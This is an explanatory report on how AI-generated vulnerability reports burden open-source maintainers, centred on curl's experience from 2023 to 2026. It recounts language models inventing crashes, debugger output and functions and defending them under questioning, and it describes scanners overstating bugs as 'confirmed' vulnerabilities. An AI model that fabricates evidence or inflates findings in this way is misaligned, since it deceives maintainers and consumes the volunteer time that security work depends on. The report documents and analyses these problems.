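# False AI-generated vulnerability reports and the cost of checking them in open-source projects

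## How a vulnerability report is handled and what a false one costs

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change. Nearly all commercial software contains some of it, and small groups of people, many of them volunteers, keep it working. A maintainer is responsible for a project and decides which fixes go into a release. Some of the bugs that maintainers fix are vulnerabilities, which an attacker can use to cause harm under conditions the software ought to withstand. Outsiders find many of these and send in vulnerability reports, sometimes hoping to earn money from a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports.

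Since 2023, language models have made false vulnerability reports very easy to write. Projects and bounty programmes began to receive polished descriptions of flaws that did not exist. In 2026 these nearly disappeared at some projects, which instead received a larger flow of reports that were mostly accurate but often presented ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Someone has to check every report, and that work is most of the burden a wrong one creates.

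### From private report to public advisory

The curl project, which maintains a widely used program and code library for transferring data over the internet, documents in unusual detail how it handles vulnerability reports. *Scrutinize our assessments* and neighbouring posts on daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describe the steps the project took with a serious flaw from autumn 2026.

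On 15 September 2026 Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported a memory error in how curl handles certain uploads. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could have used it to run code on the victim's machine. Private reports to curl go through HackerOne, a website that passes vulnerability reports to projects. Only the reporter and curl's security team can read them there. Someone on the team first confirms that a human has seen the report, which usually happened within an hour in 2025, according to daniel.haxx.se's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

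The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a report is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lists four possible verdicts: intended behaviour, an ordinary bug, a feature request or a vulnerability. Only a vulnerability continues through the security process. At curl in 2025, a team of seven experienced maintainers triaged reports. Several of them usually looked at each report, which took from hours to days.

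A good reproducer, which is a script or input that triggers the reported problem, greatly shortens the work. Tong supplied a complete one, packaged so that the team could run it, and they confirmed the flaw within hours. If the reporter doesn't supply one, the maintainers have to build it themselves, because they also need it to test the eventual fix.

Next the team rates the flaw's severity as Low, Medium, High or Critical. This flaw could let an attacker run their own code, which is about as bad as an outcome can be, but a successful attack depended on a memory layout that differs between systems, and an attempt would most likely cause only a crash. The team rated it High. Under curl's disclosure policy, the fix for a High or Critical flaw stays in a private copy of the code until at most 48 hours before release, and the team warns operating-system distributors no more than seven days before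 release. Meanwhile, the team writes a public advisory explaining what the flaw does, which versions are affected and how to fix it. It also assigns a CVE, an entry with a unique identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, in this case CVE-2026-92392. The team shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six and, according to curl's vulnerability records, released the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report.

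Judging severity is less objective than the other steps. In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that searches for vulnerabilities, reported a flaw in how curl handles cookies. Curl's advisory, *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), rates the flaw Low because an attacker has no control over the memory that curl wrongly reads. OSV, a public vulnerability database, lists the same flaw in its own *CVE-2025-9086* (2025) with a score of 7.5 out of 10, or High. That score uses CVSS, a common formula that curl refuses to use, and reflects an attack that is easy to carry out over the network and can stop the software from working. A maintainer who complains that a reporter has inflated the severity may therefore be using a different scale from the reporter's.

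### Why the work is urgent and private

GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* compares a vulnerability to a faulty front-door lock, which the owner would tell the household about but not announce in a note on the door. Anyone who learns of a flaw before the fix is out can attack the people who run the software, and even testing a patch in public can reveal the flaw. Maintainers often face a deadline too, because reporters commonly agree to stay silent only for a fixed period, by default usually 90 days at most, before they publish.

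Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go security team, taught new members that a maintainer may ignore any feedback except a vulnerability report. Valsorda (2026) explains in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the reporter was giving the project scarce insight and time to ship a fix, and the project owed prompt answers and credit in return. One maintainer interviewed for GitHub's *An analysis on developer-security researcher interactions in the vulnerability disclosure process* (2021) wondered whether to drop paid work for a newly reported flaw, and sometimes did if it was critical enough.

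Secrecy also cuts maintainers off from help. OpenSSF advises projects to restrict knowledge of unfixed flaws to a small team on a "need to know" basis, and in a project with one to five maintainers that team may be all of them. Seth Larson, who triages security reports for open-source projects, raised the problem in a December 2024 post, which he announced to his subscribers in *Slop security reports for open source* (Larson, 2024). ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* quotes him as writing that the sensitivity of reports discourages maintainers "from sharing their experiences or asking for help". A maintainer with a baffling report cannot post it on a forum to ask whether it makes sense to anyone else, and cannot easily find out whether other projects received similar reports that week.

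*A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024), which drew on a survey of 80 maintainers and interviews with 22, found that some accept vulnerability reports in public or ignore them altogether, even after earlier vulnerabilities in their own projects. Valsorda now thinks the old reasons for keeping reports private no longer hold, because attackers can ask a language model for the same flaws and few people can tell which findings are real. On 26 October 2026, curl began asking people to report Low and Medium severity flaws in its public issue tracker, hoping that more people would share the work. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws.

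### Four kinds of wasted effort

A fabricated report contains invented evidence, such as a function that does not exist or a crash that never happened. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one sent to curl in which the function, debugger session, crash and processor readings were all invented. A maintainer can quickly confirm that a function does not exist. Checking an invented crash takes longer, because the maintainer has to build the right version, follow the steps, and, when nothing happens, decide whether the reporter made it up or used a different setup. Code attached to the report may not help. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes and many other projects, has seen supposed proofs that do not compile, and others in which the model wrote code resembling the project's and attacked that, which proves nothing about the real software.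 Questioning the reporter can also fail to settle the matter. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, says in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that many people who submit reports now lack the knowledge to answer maintainers' questions.

In an overclaimed report, the reproducer works, but the reporter wrongly calls a real behaviour or bug a vulnerability or inflates its severity. Running the code therefore doesn't do much to show whether the report is valid. The maintainer has to work out who could trigger the bug, what access that person would already need, and what they would gain. She then compares the answer with the project's threat model, which sets out the attackers and conditions the project defends against and so defines what counts as a vulnerability. For instance, if a program already requires full administrator rights, its user's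 ability to perform privileged actions is not a flaw. curl's policy excludes small memory leaks and, usually, simple crashes that a malicious server can trigger, because such a server can do comparable harm by stalling. A large leak can still qualify, so someone has to decide whether a given leak is large enough.

Other reporters describe documented behaviour as a flaw. Stenberg says it is common at curl for someone to make the software do something odd and for a maintainer to point out that the manual describes that effect or warns against that use. For example, a server can send text containing control codes that change what a terminal displays, and curl passes them on by design. To refute such a report, the maintainer must find the relevant passage and show that it covers the case. This is normally the easiest of these arguments to win, though under curl's policy a dispute over what the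 documentation means may end with the team agreeing that there is a security problem.

A duplicate report describes a flaw that someone else has already reported or fixed, and it may be entirely accurate. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) describe a dozen people finding the same problem at around the same time and all reporting it. Two such reports can differ in title, wording and reproducer, so the maintainer must understand the new one well enough to recognise that it has the same cause as an earlier one. The maintainer must also search unpublished reports as well as past fixes. The reporter could not have checked the unpublished reports because outsiders cannot see them.

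In a complaint quoted by ITPro, Stenberg wrote that the team spends longer on a bad report before closing it when the report looks better. According to *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*, reports are now often as long as a blog post, and maintainers need more time to judge them whether or not the flaw is real. Polish is also a poor guide to the evidence. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!*, a finished report can leave out the model's uncertainty and failed attempts.

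### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Even a conscientious reporter with a good tool will meet a lot of false alarms, for a reason that is purely arithmetical. Suppose a tool examines a program function by function. Let *d* be its detection rate, the share of flawed functions that it flags (researchers also call this recall). Let *f* be its false-alarm rate, the share of sound functions that it flags, and *p* the share of all functions that are really flawed. Precision is the share of the tool's findings that are correct. Some companies publish it as a "true positive rate", which is confusing, because statisticians use that term for the detection rate. Correct alarms make up *d* × *p* of all functions and false ones *f* × (1 − *p*), so:

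precision = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

In a hypothetical example, a tool checks a program of 10,000 functions, 10 of which have a vulnerability. It catches 90% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, so it finds 9 flaws and raises about 100 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its findings that are correct, is 9 out of 109, or roughly 8%. Finding the tenth flaw too would raise its precision only to 9%. For half of its findings to be correct, the tool would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%. On a test set in which half the functions are flawed, the original tool's precision would be about 99%.

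Test results therefore mean little unless we know what share of the tested code was flawed. In an extreme case, *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested only vulnerable functions, so false alarms were impossible and precision was necessarily 1.0, as the paper notes. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead ran eleven tools, seven of them based on language models, on 24 active open-source projects and modules. Of 6,442 sampled warnings, 5,896 (92%) were false. An AI model did most of the labelling, and people checked samples of it. The share of false warnings varied widely, and the lowest was 9% for C and C++ code and 32% for Java. High precision is hard to achieve when vulnerabilities are rare, but it is possible if the false-alarm rate is low enough.

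Maintainers see the confirmation rate, which is the share of vulnerability reports that the receiving project accepts as vulnerabilities. It can be higher than a tool's precision if reporters remove bad findings before sending them, or lower if the findings are real bugs but fall outside the project's threat model. Filtering is easier when the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If findings marked 90% certain are correct nine times in ten, a reporter can set a sensible cut-off, but if every finding is marked with the same certainty, somebody has to check them all.

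### Who pays for the checking

Robinson gave the most quoted estimate of that work, telling Axios that a report becomes burdensome "if it takes a maintainer two to eight hours" of time that nobody has budgeted for. Aniszczyk and colleagues, including Robinson, later put the range at one to eight hours. Both estimates come from experienced people's judgement, not a timing study, though they fit the "hours to days" that both Stenberg and CNCF report. Robinson estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, which is 4 to 24 hours of work at two to eight hours each. Some projects now receive hundreds at one time. At the same rate, 100 reports would take one person 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty working weeks.

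Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes a simple scan that the company had a language model run on one of its own applications, which is 1.8 million lines long. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in fees and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours, most of a working year for one engineer. At Contrast's rate of $72 an hour, the review would cost about $128,000, or $36 per finding, compared with about nine cents to produce each one.

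Contrast's article ends by recommending the kind of runtime monitoring that the company sells. The half hour is an assumption, and the company admits that many of the findings do not merit review. It also chose the cheapest kind of scan for this comparison. A more elaborate scan gave better findings, but Contrast estimated the fees for the same code at $43,000 to $107,000, so the 400-to-1 ratio does not apply to every scan. Contrast was scanning its own code, and a company that pays for both the scan and the review has good reason to stop when the findings are not worth reading. But an outsider who scans an open-source project and forwards the results pays only the $315 for the scan, while the maintainers spend hours reviewing the findings.

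## Invented flaws reported to curl, 2023 to January 2026

Curl dates from November 1996 and has grown from 100 lines of code to about 180,000. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk Daniel Stenberg gave that February, reports his estimate that up to 30 billion copies are in use in phones, cars, games consoles and other internet-connected devices. Stenberg is the project's only full-time employee. The other six members of its security team have much less time for curl, some perhaps only three hours a week, as he wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

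curl began running a bug bounty through HackerOne in April 2019. In autumn 2024 Stenberg reviewed its first five and a half years in *curl bug-bounty stats* and called it an astounding success. Of 477 reports, the team had confirmed 73 (15%) as vulnerabilities and another 92 (19%) as ordinary bugs, while 311 (65%) were neither. Most reports had therefore always been wrong, but the errors were usually obvious, and the team normally dismissed such reports in a few minutes. For example, a surprising number of people complained of "information exposure" on curl's website, although the entire website is already in a public code repository.

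### The first inventions

In autumn 2023, the day before curl was due to publish a High-severity flaw, CVE-2023-38545, someone falsely reported that the code changes for it had already leaked onto the internet, which would have given attackers a head start. The report mixed up details from older curl flaws whose fixes the team had already published. The reporter mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and knowing this helped the team close the report quickly.

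The next report took most of a day. On the morning of 28 December 2023, a user called hackers_ filed *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*. The user pointed to a line of curl's code that copies text into a fixed amount of memory with strcpy, a C function that does not check whether the text fits. If it doesn't fit, the excess overwrites adjacent memory, which is called a buffer overflow. The line was real, and programmers distrust strcpy for this reason. But the steps to reproduce the problem amounted to sending an oversized value and observing that strcpy lacks a check. The report included no script and showed no crash. The code around that line already tested the length, as a reader later noted in a comment under Stenberg's account of the case.

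At first sight, Stenberg found nothing wrong with the report. It was in good English and proposed a fix, and the reporter had a decent reputation score on HackerOne. Nineteen minutes after he started, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow, so he asked where it was. Several rounds of questions and invented answers followed before he closed the report that afternoon. One answer began by offering to elaborate on "the concerns raised by the triager". The triager was Stenberg, so the reporter had probably pasted Stenberg's question into a chatbot and pasted back the reply.

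He described both cases on 2 January 2024 in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, his first public warning on the subject. He predicted that curl would receive more such reports.

### An HTTP/3 attack that never ran

Stenberg's favourite example is *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, which a user called evilginx filed on 4 May 2025. It is laid out like a professional security test, with numbered chapters on setup, attack, crash analysis and defence. HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages, and it can run many streams of data over one connection. Evilginx claimed that a malicious server could make stream 3 depend on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3, and that this loop would corrupt curl's memory, crash it and perhaps let the attacker run code.

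To reproduce the attack, a maintainer first had to modify aioquic, a real Python library for HTTP/3, with the report's patch. The patch did not apply to recent versions of aioquic, as Purdy (2025) reports in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting "AI slop" vulnerabilities*. Harry Sintonen, who had earned more from curl's bounty than anyone else, found that the patch contained changes to code that did not exist.

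The next piece of evidence was a session in GDB, a debugger that lets developers pause a program and inspect its memory. Evilginx said the session would show curl crashing in a function that handles HTTP/3 priority messages. Neither curl nor the libraries it uses contain that function, so a real GDB session could not have shown a crash there.

Evilginx also claimed that after the crash the maintainer would find the letter A repeated eight times in one of the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on. Security testers often fill their input with As because the pattern is easy to spot in memory, and the attack script did send long runs of them. The invented result was therefore consistent with the script, and someone who read the report without running anything would have found it quite persuasive. The crash does not happen, as Stenberg told his audience. The rest of the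 report was padding: a rule for detecting the attack in network traffic, advice on defences and a risk rating of High.

Questioning the reporter only created more work, because each answer gave the maintainers something else to look up. When the curl team said that the patch had failed, evilginx explained what a cyclic dependency is, though nobody had asked, and gave basic instructions for applying patches, but never sent a working one. According to Sintonen, the reporter also answered objections by citing other versions of the components, with identifiers that matched no real version. Stenberg admits that he was still inexperienced with such reports and wasted far too much time on this one.

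In September 2025, a bug reporter claimed to have found an overflow in how curl handles cookies, but the attached demonstration never ran any of curl's code. After a maintainer pointed this out, the reporter immediately withdrew the claim, apologised for the noise and offered to send a proper reproducer "should I find an issue". A Hacker News discussion quotes the retraction, and one commenter there thought a chatbot had written it too.

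### What came from the model and what from the reporter

These disclosures are limited evidence about language models. They show that a model could produce a detailed and consistent account of a crash that never happened, then either defend it or drop it with an apology when a maintainer objected. They can't show how often models did this, because maintainers saw only the output that people chose to send, not the chats in which a model found nothing. They also can't show why models invent evidence, which takes controlled experiments.

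Maintainers also rarely saw the prompts used to generate reports. One reporter accidentally pasted the prompt into the report, and it ended with "and make it sound alarming".

The claim that a model wrote a report is usually an inference. Stenberg looks for signs such as flawless English, excessive politeness, capitalised titles and bullet points in every paragraph. He cautioned in 2024 that a few such signs prove little, because someone who writes poor English may reasonably use a chatbot to describe a real flaw.

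The reporters would have known that their reports were false if they had searched for the HTTP/3 function or run the attack script once. Stenberg calls the human in these exchanges a "copy-and-paste proxy" between the maintainer and the chatbot.

It is harder to tell whether such people are careless or dishonest. Sintonen thinks that evilginx deliberately targeted companies that lack the experts to investigate a report and find it cheaper to pay. He pointed to the account's public record on HackerOne, which seemed to show that other organisations had paid, though the payments do not prove that those reports were also false. Stenberg thinks that many reporters are sincere and that AI companies' marketing has misled them into believing a chatbot can find vulnerabilities on request.

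In May 2025 Stenberg wrote that curl had not received a single valid security report made with AI help. By February 2026 the project had fixed more than 100 bugs found with AI tools, some of them from the companies Aisle and ZeroPath. These tools were specialised, which explains at least part of the change, but Stenberg insists that a skilled person has to decide which of their findings are real and important.

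### Many more reports, hardly fewer real flaws

In his December 2024 post, Larson, security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, added his own examples to Stenberg's. He inferred from the projects he could see that such reports were probably reaching open-source projects on a large scale, and he called this "a very concerning trend". His sample was small, but Stenberg says that many projects contacted him with the same complaint once he began to speak out about it.

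The decline at curl began slowly in the second half of 2024 and became much worse in 2025. By then Stenberg was calling the reports "AI slop", meaning the unchecked output of a language model. In July 2025 he estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were slop and only about 5% had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. Sources give different totals for the bounty because he gave successive counts.

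| Stenberg's count as of | Confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019 | Rewards since 2019 | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 64 | over $70,000 | 15% since 2019 |
| Autumn 2024 | 73 | $84,260 | 15% since 2019 |
| July 2025 | 81 | over $90,000 | about 5% in 2025 |
| January 2026 | 87 | over $100,000 | below 5% since the start of 2025 |

A slop share of 20% cannot explain this fall. If the other 80% of submissions had been as good as before, about 12% of all submissions would still have been genuine. For slop alone to lower the rate to 5%, it would have to make up about two thirds of submissions. In February 2026 Stenberg estimated slop's share at 30 to 70%, but warned that the exact rate is hard to assess. The July percentage also comes from a small sample. Two reports a week for half a year is about 50 reports, and 5% of those is two or three flaws.

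So either there was much more AI slop than the team could recognise, or reports written by people had got worse too. Stenberg blames both. In July 2025 he complained of "human slop", meaning equally bad reports that the team cannot immediately identify as AI-made, though it often suspects they are. People also write bad reports without AI. Some have reported, for instance, that curl can read files on the user's own computer when given a file address, which is the intended behaviour.

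Stenberg also wondered whether the bounty's first five years had used up the flaws that were easy to find. His totals give this little support. The team confirmed 14 vulnerabilities between autumn 2024 and January 2026, or nearly one a month, which is only slightly below the earlier pace. However, the team had to find them among many more reports.

Each report took three or four team members between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight reports came in during one week of July 2025. Stenberg could spend three hours on a bad report and still have time for other things, but a colleague with only three hours a week for curl could spend all of them on one.

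### A question, a ban and public ridicule

After the HTTP/3 report, Stenberg announced two new rules. Anyone filing a report through HackerOne had to state whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the submission, and those who had could expect follow-up questions asking them to prove that a thinking person was involved. The team would instantly ban anyone who submitted what it judged to be slop.

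Asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. HackerOne's reputation system had the same weakness. Users lose points when a project closes their report as "not applicable", which worries established researchers but hardly matters to someone who can open another account.

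HackerOne's policy did not forbid AI. Alex Rice, its co-founder and technology chief, told Purdy that the company treats reports with hallucinated vulnerabilities as spam. He also said that report quality was rising overall because AI helps people express themselves, especially in a second language. This doesn't contradict Stenberg's experience, since Rice was describing HackerOne as a whole and curl may have been unlucky. HackerOne promotes its own AI tools, so it had a reason to be optimistic about AI's effect on reports. Stenberg asked the company more than once for stronger ways to block bad reporters.

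Stenberg thought public ridicule worked a little better, though not well enough to stop the reports. He kept a public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which grew from 21 entries in July 2025 to 36 in November. Later reporters apparently learned little from the list, if they saw it. Five of the 36 titles mention strcpy, the function from the 2023 WebSocket report, and another entry again claims a buffer overflow in the WebSocket code.

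In his weekly letter of 16 January 2026, Stenberg recounts a long discussion with someone who accused him of having "ruined their professional life" by mocking their vulnerability report on social media. He thought this was exaggerated, because he knew the person only by an alias. He still defends making fun of people who report things they don't understand and can't reproduce, but the conversation reminded him that they are often ordinary people who have been misled and might learn from it. This person could have been a teenager who had made one mistake.

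### The end of the bounty

Curl's bounty offered $500 for a Low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a Critical one. By autumn 2024 nobody had found a Critical flaw through it, and the average reward was $1,220. Still, Stenberg suspected that the top prize attracted people. He first suggested dropping the rewards in July 2025 and gave himself the rest of the year to think about it.

In the second week of January 2026 the team received seven reports within sixteen hours. They took a good while to check because some described real bugs, but none turned out to be a vulnerability. By 16 January the team had received 20 reports that year. Stenberg had proposed removing the bounty from curl's documentation on 14 January, and he explained the decision on 26 January in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). By his count then, the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000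 in rewards. The programme ended on 31 January, and curl has paid nothing for reports since.

Stenberg gave three reasons: AI slop, worse reports from humans, and reporters who seemed more interested in finding flaws in curl than in improving it. These reporters would argue at length that their findings were critical but would not help write a fix. According to curl's revised documentation, a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" (quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*).

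Stenberg had considered charging a fee to submit a report and refunding it if the report was good. He rejected this because international payments and refunds would create extra work and a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings.

The evidence that money was the cause is mixed. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as those for Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that over the past year curl's reports had risen sharply while theirs had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Money alone therefore cannot explain what happened to curl, and Stenberg concedes that he does not know why his project suffered more. Projects without bounties also attract bad reports. After Stenberg's February talk, an audience member described a 600% increase at a project that had never offered a bounty.

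Stenberg had doubted that ending the rewards would be enough, because reporters who sincerely believe they are helping do not need to be paid. On 4 February 2026 he wrote that, based on early data, the change "may not make much difference". When he ended the rewards, he had also moved private reports from HackerOne to GitHub, partly to make the break obvious. By 25 February, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he was calling that move a mistake. Curl returned to HackerOne, where from March the team faced a growing number of reports about real bugs.

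## Real bugs reported to curl as vulnerabilities, from March 2026

The first useful AI-assisted reports reached curl while the invented ones were still getting worse. Google's Big Sleep team reported the cookie flaw CVE-2025-9086 on 11 August 2025. Stenberg calls it the first report to curl in which someone seemed to have used AI to find a real security problem, though he could not tell how much of the work the AI had done.

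In mid-September Joshua Rogers, a security researcher new to the project, reported a bug in a rarely used login method for file transfers. The bug was real, but the feature was already broken for other reasons, so no attacker could have reached the bug. The team deleted the feature. Rogers then reported more than 200 other suspected problems, most of them found with ZeroPath's tool. Stenberg and his colleague Stefan Eissing worked through the list within a couple of days and made about 50 fixes. Some of the remaining reports were false alarms, and many were too minor to bother with.

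Rogers then sent lists of 47 and 158 more. Stanislav Fort of Aisle sent about twenty, and separately reported a vulnerability that the team confirmed. By Stenberg's weekly letter of 17 October 2025, the total had reached 809 suspected problems, and the team had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. Most had led to no fix, but Stenberg was delighted with them. Few were obviously wrong, and even the ones he dismissed often taught him something. It probably also helped that Rogers and Fort had presented them as possible problems to look into, rather than claiming that each was a vulnerability.

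The curl team already ran several conventional analysers and fixed everything they flagged. But those tools have to build the program first, and curl supports too many combinations of systems and optional components for anyone to build them all. The AI tools read all the source code without building it. They also compare the code with the programmers' comments. In one case a comment described a value as optional although the code would crash without it, and the team corrected the comment. An outdated comment can cause such a tool to report a bug that does not exist.

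### More reports, and more of them accurate

In April 2026, a month after curl went back to HackerOne, Stenberg wrote in a post called *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. The share of reports confirmed had gone from below 5% back up to 15–16%. Almost every reporter now used AI to some extent.

Reports kept arriving faster. A new one came every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 18 April 2026. On 14 May, a public holiday in Sweden, the team received 18 within 24 hours, which Stenberg compared in his letter of 18 May 2026 to two months' worth of reports two years earlier. By late May the team was averaging more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

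The confirmation rate had only returned to its old level, so it does not reflect most of the improvement. The share of reports describing ordinary bugs rose from 19% in the bounty's first years to about 43% in 2026. Together with confirmed vulnerabilities, this meant that more than half of the reports identified something worth fixing, compared with about a third before. Roughly four in ten still did not, presumably because many were duplicates or described documented behaviour.

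Curl published 18 vulnerabilities with its June release, a record, then nine in September and 22 in October. By Stenberg's count, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, nearly as many as the 87 that the bounty had produced in almost seven years. One of the June flaws had been in curl since March 2001. In his weekly letter of 26 June 2026, Stenberg suggested tracking the age of newly reported flaws to judge when the flood of reports is ending, because their age should fall once the tools have found the old ones. The median age was then still over six years. He was sure the flood would end, but did not know whether it would take six months or four years.

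Fabricated reports have almost disappeared since spring 2026, but on 14 August the team banned a reporter whom an AI had, in Stenberg's words, "grossly misled". The end of the bounty is probably not the main reason for the decline. Stenberg had seen little effect from it in early February, and more than twenty other projects had confirmed the same trend in his informal poll by 11 April 2026, according to his weekly letter. Better models and tools are a more plausible explanation, but reporters rarely mention which ones they used, so curl's records cannot show whether it is correct.

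Accurate reports can be more tiring than invented ones because the team has to act on them. Stenberg, who already worked 50 hours a week, wrote in May that his wife had told him for the first time that she was concerned about his hours. He spent almost every day checking reports, corresponding with the people who sent them, and writing fixes and advisories. In his letter of 5 June 2026, he mentioned an apology to curl's contributors for the many proposed changes he had not had time to review.

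### Two misplaced dots

The curl team fixes real bugs whether or not they are vulnerabilities, but when it publishes one as a vulnerability, security teams around the world have to update their copies of curl. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) argues that curl should not make everyone do this work for a flaw that will never hurt anybody.

In his example, curl could accept a security certificate it should have rejected if the hostname in a web address started with a dot. This might let an impostor pose as the real site. However, the internet's naming system does not allow such hostnames, so the victim's computer could find the site only if someone had already changed its local settings. An attacker would normally need privileged access to the machine to do that. The team fixed the bug in December 2025, rated it "lower than LOW" and refused to give it a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE,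 which helps run the CVE catalogue. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and ruled in curl's favour on 24 June 2026.

On the same day, curl published CVE-2026-8924, a flaw in how it handled hostnames that end with a dot, which are legal. Curl is supposed to refuse cookies set for all of "co.uk", but a site using such a hostname could bypass the check and set one. Curl would then send that cookie to unrelated British sites with the same kind of address.

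In both cases a stray dot got past a security check, and a tool could find either mistake by reading the code. Deciding which one is a vulnerability also requires knowing which names can occur in practice and what access the attacker would already need. In October Stenberg told a Swedish technical meeting that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding this kind of context. He has also pointed out that human reporters have the same weakness.

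### Five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. It gave selected organisations early access, and the Linux Foundation offered Stenberg access too. He never received it, so someone who already had access scanned curl for him.

Stenberg received the results on 6 May. They covered 178,000 lines of code and included five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says he found the word "confirmed" amusing, since only the AI had confirmed them. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one as a vulnerability and rated it Low. Three were false positives describing limitations that curl's documentation already explained, and the team judged the fifth to be a bug but not a vulnerability.

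Several copies of Mythos read different files, and the main session then checked each suspected flaw against the source code before recording it. This can catch a misreading of the code, but it does not establish whether the manual already covers the behaviour or whether curl's maintainers would consider it a vulnerability.

The scan also produced about twenty bugs that Mythos had classed as not security problems, and hardly any of these were false. Mythos was therefore much more reliable about whether a bug existed than about whether it was a vulnerability. Its "confirmed" label was badly calibrated, though five findings are too few to estimate an error rate.

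Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He acknowledges that his evidence is limited. He had results from one scan of one program, and the easier bugs were already gone because earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl. He still thinks that AI tools are significantly better at finding flaws than any earlier kind of analyser, and that projects that don't use them leave flaws for attackers to find.

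A month later, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably with its models. The resulting list had 22 items, and the curl project accepted one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 12 June 2026. The others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

### Forty-five findings from OSS Scanner

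At the end of October, curl maintainer Max Dymond enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source software. Early on 5 November, an automated email arrived with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The scanner had rated one Medium and 44 Low. Each came with a report and a reproducer, and many with a suggested fix. The email also included 23 findings that the scanner classed as ordinary bugs. The team left these for later.

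Stenberg posted the 45 reports in curl's public issue tracker over several days to avoid overwhelming his colleagues. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of Low severity, including the one that the scanner had rated Medium. Another 36 were bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three were not bugs. In the remaining report, the scanner had flagged correct code as a flaw, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

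| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Just bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to autumn 2024 (477 reports) | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| 2026, before the OSS Scanner batch | 15–16% (April figure) | about 43% | roughly 42% |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 (5 findings) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 (45 findings) | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The jump from 43% to 80% somewhat exaggerates this tendency. The share of ordinary bugs was so high partly because very few of the scanner's findings were simply wrong.

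A fairer comparison leaves out the reports that described no real problem. Curl accepted five of the scanner's 41 real findings (12%) as vulnerabilities. The equivalent rate for reports earlier in 2026 was about 26%, which would have meant 11 vulnerabilities in this batch. But curl had recently raised its standard for a Low vulnerability, and Stenberg does not say how many borderline findings became ordinary bugs as a result. If that change alone accounted for six, the scanner was no more likely than other reporters that year to report an ordinary bug as a vulnerability.

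The scanner rated nearly everything Low in severity. Most of its mistakes were about whether a flaw was slightly dangerous or not dangerous at all, and curl was changing the threshold between the two at the time.

The reports still made work for the maintainers. A few of the suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to read a long report and write the fix themselves. Eleven of the 41 problems were still unresolved when Stenberg published his account. Most were theoretical, and no user had ever complained about them.

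### The serious flaw from the same scanner

Before curl enrolled, Luna Tong used OSS Scanner to find CVE-2026-92392, the High-severity flaw she reported on 15 September. It is a "use-after-free", in which a program gives up a piece of memory but later uses it as if it still held the old contents. If an attacker can put new data there in the meantime, the program may treat that data as its own instructions.

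In this case a malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl kept a reference to a transfer it had already discarded. While shutting down, curl could then place data from the server in the memory that transfer had used, and act on that data. A successful attack was unlikely, but the flaw was rated High, and curl had published only two others with that rating since 2021. In May Stenberg had noted with relief that almost nobody was finding terrible flaws.

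The Mythos scan that month had covered the same part of curl and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Unless the mistake entered the code over the summer, Mythos missed it, so a clean result from one scan is weak evidence that the code is safe.

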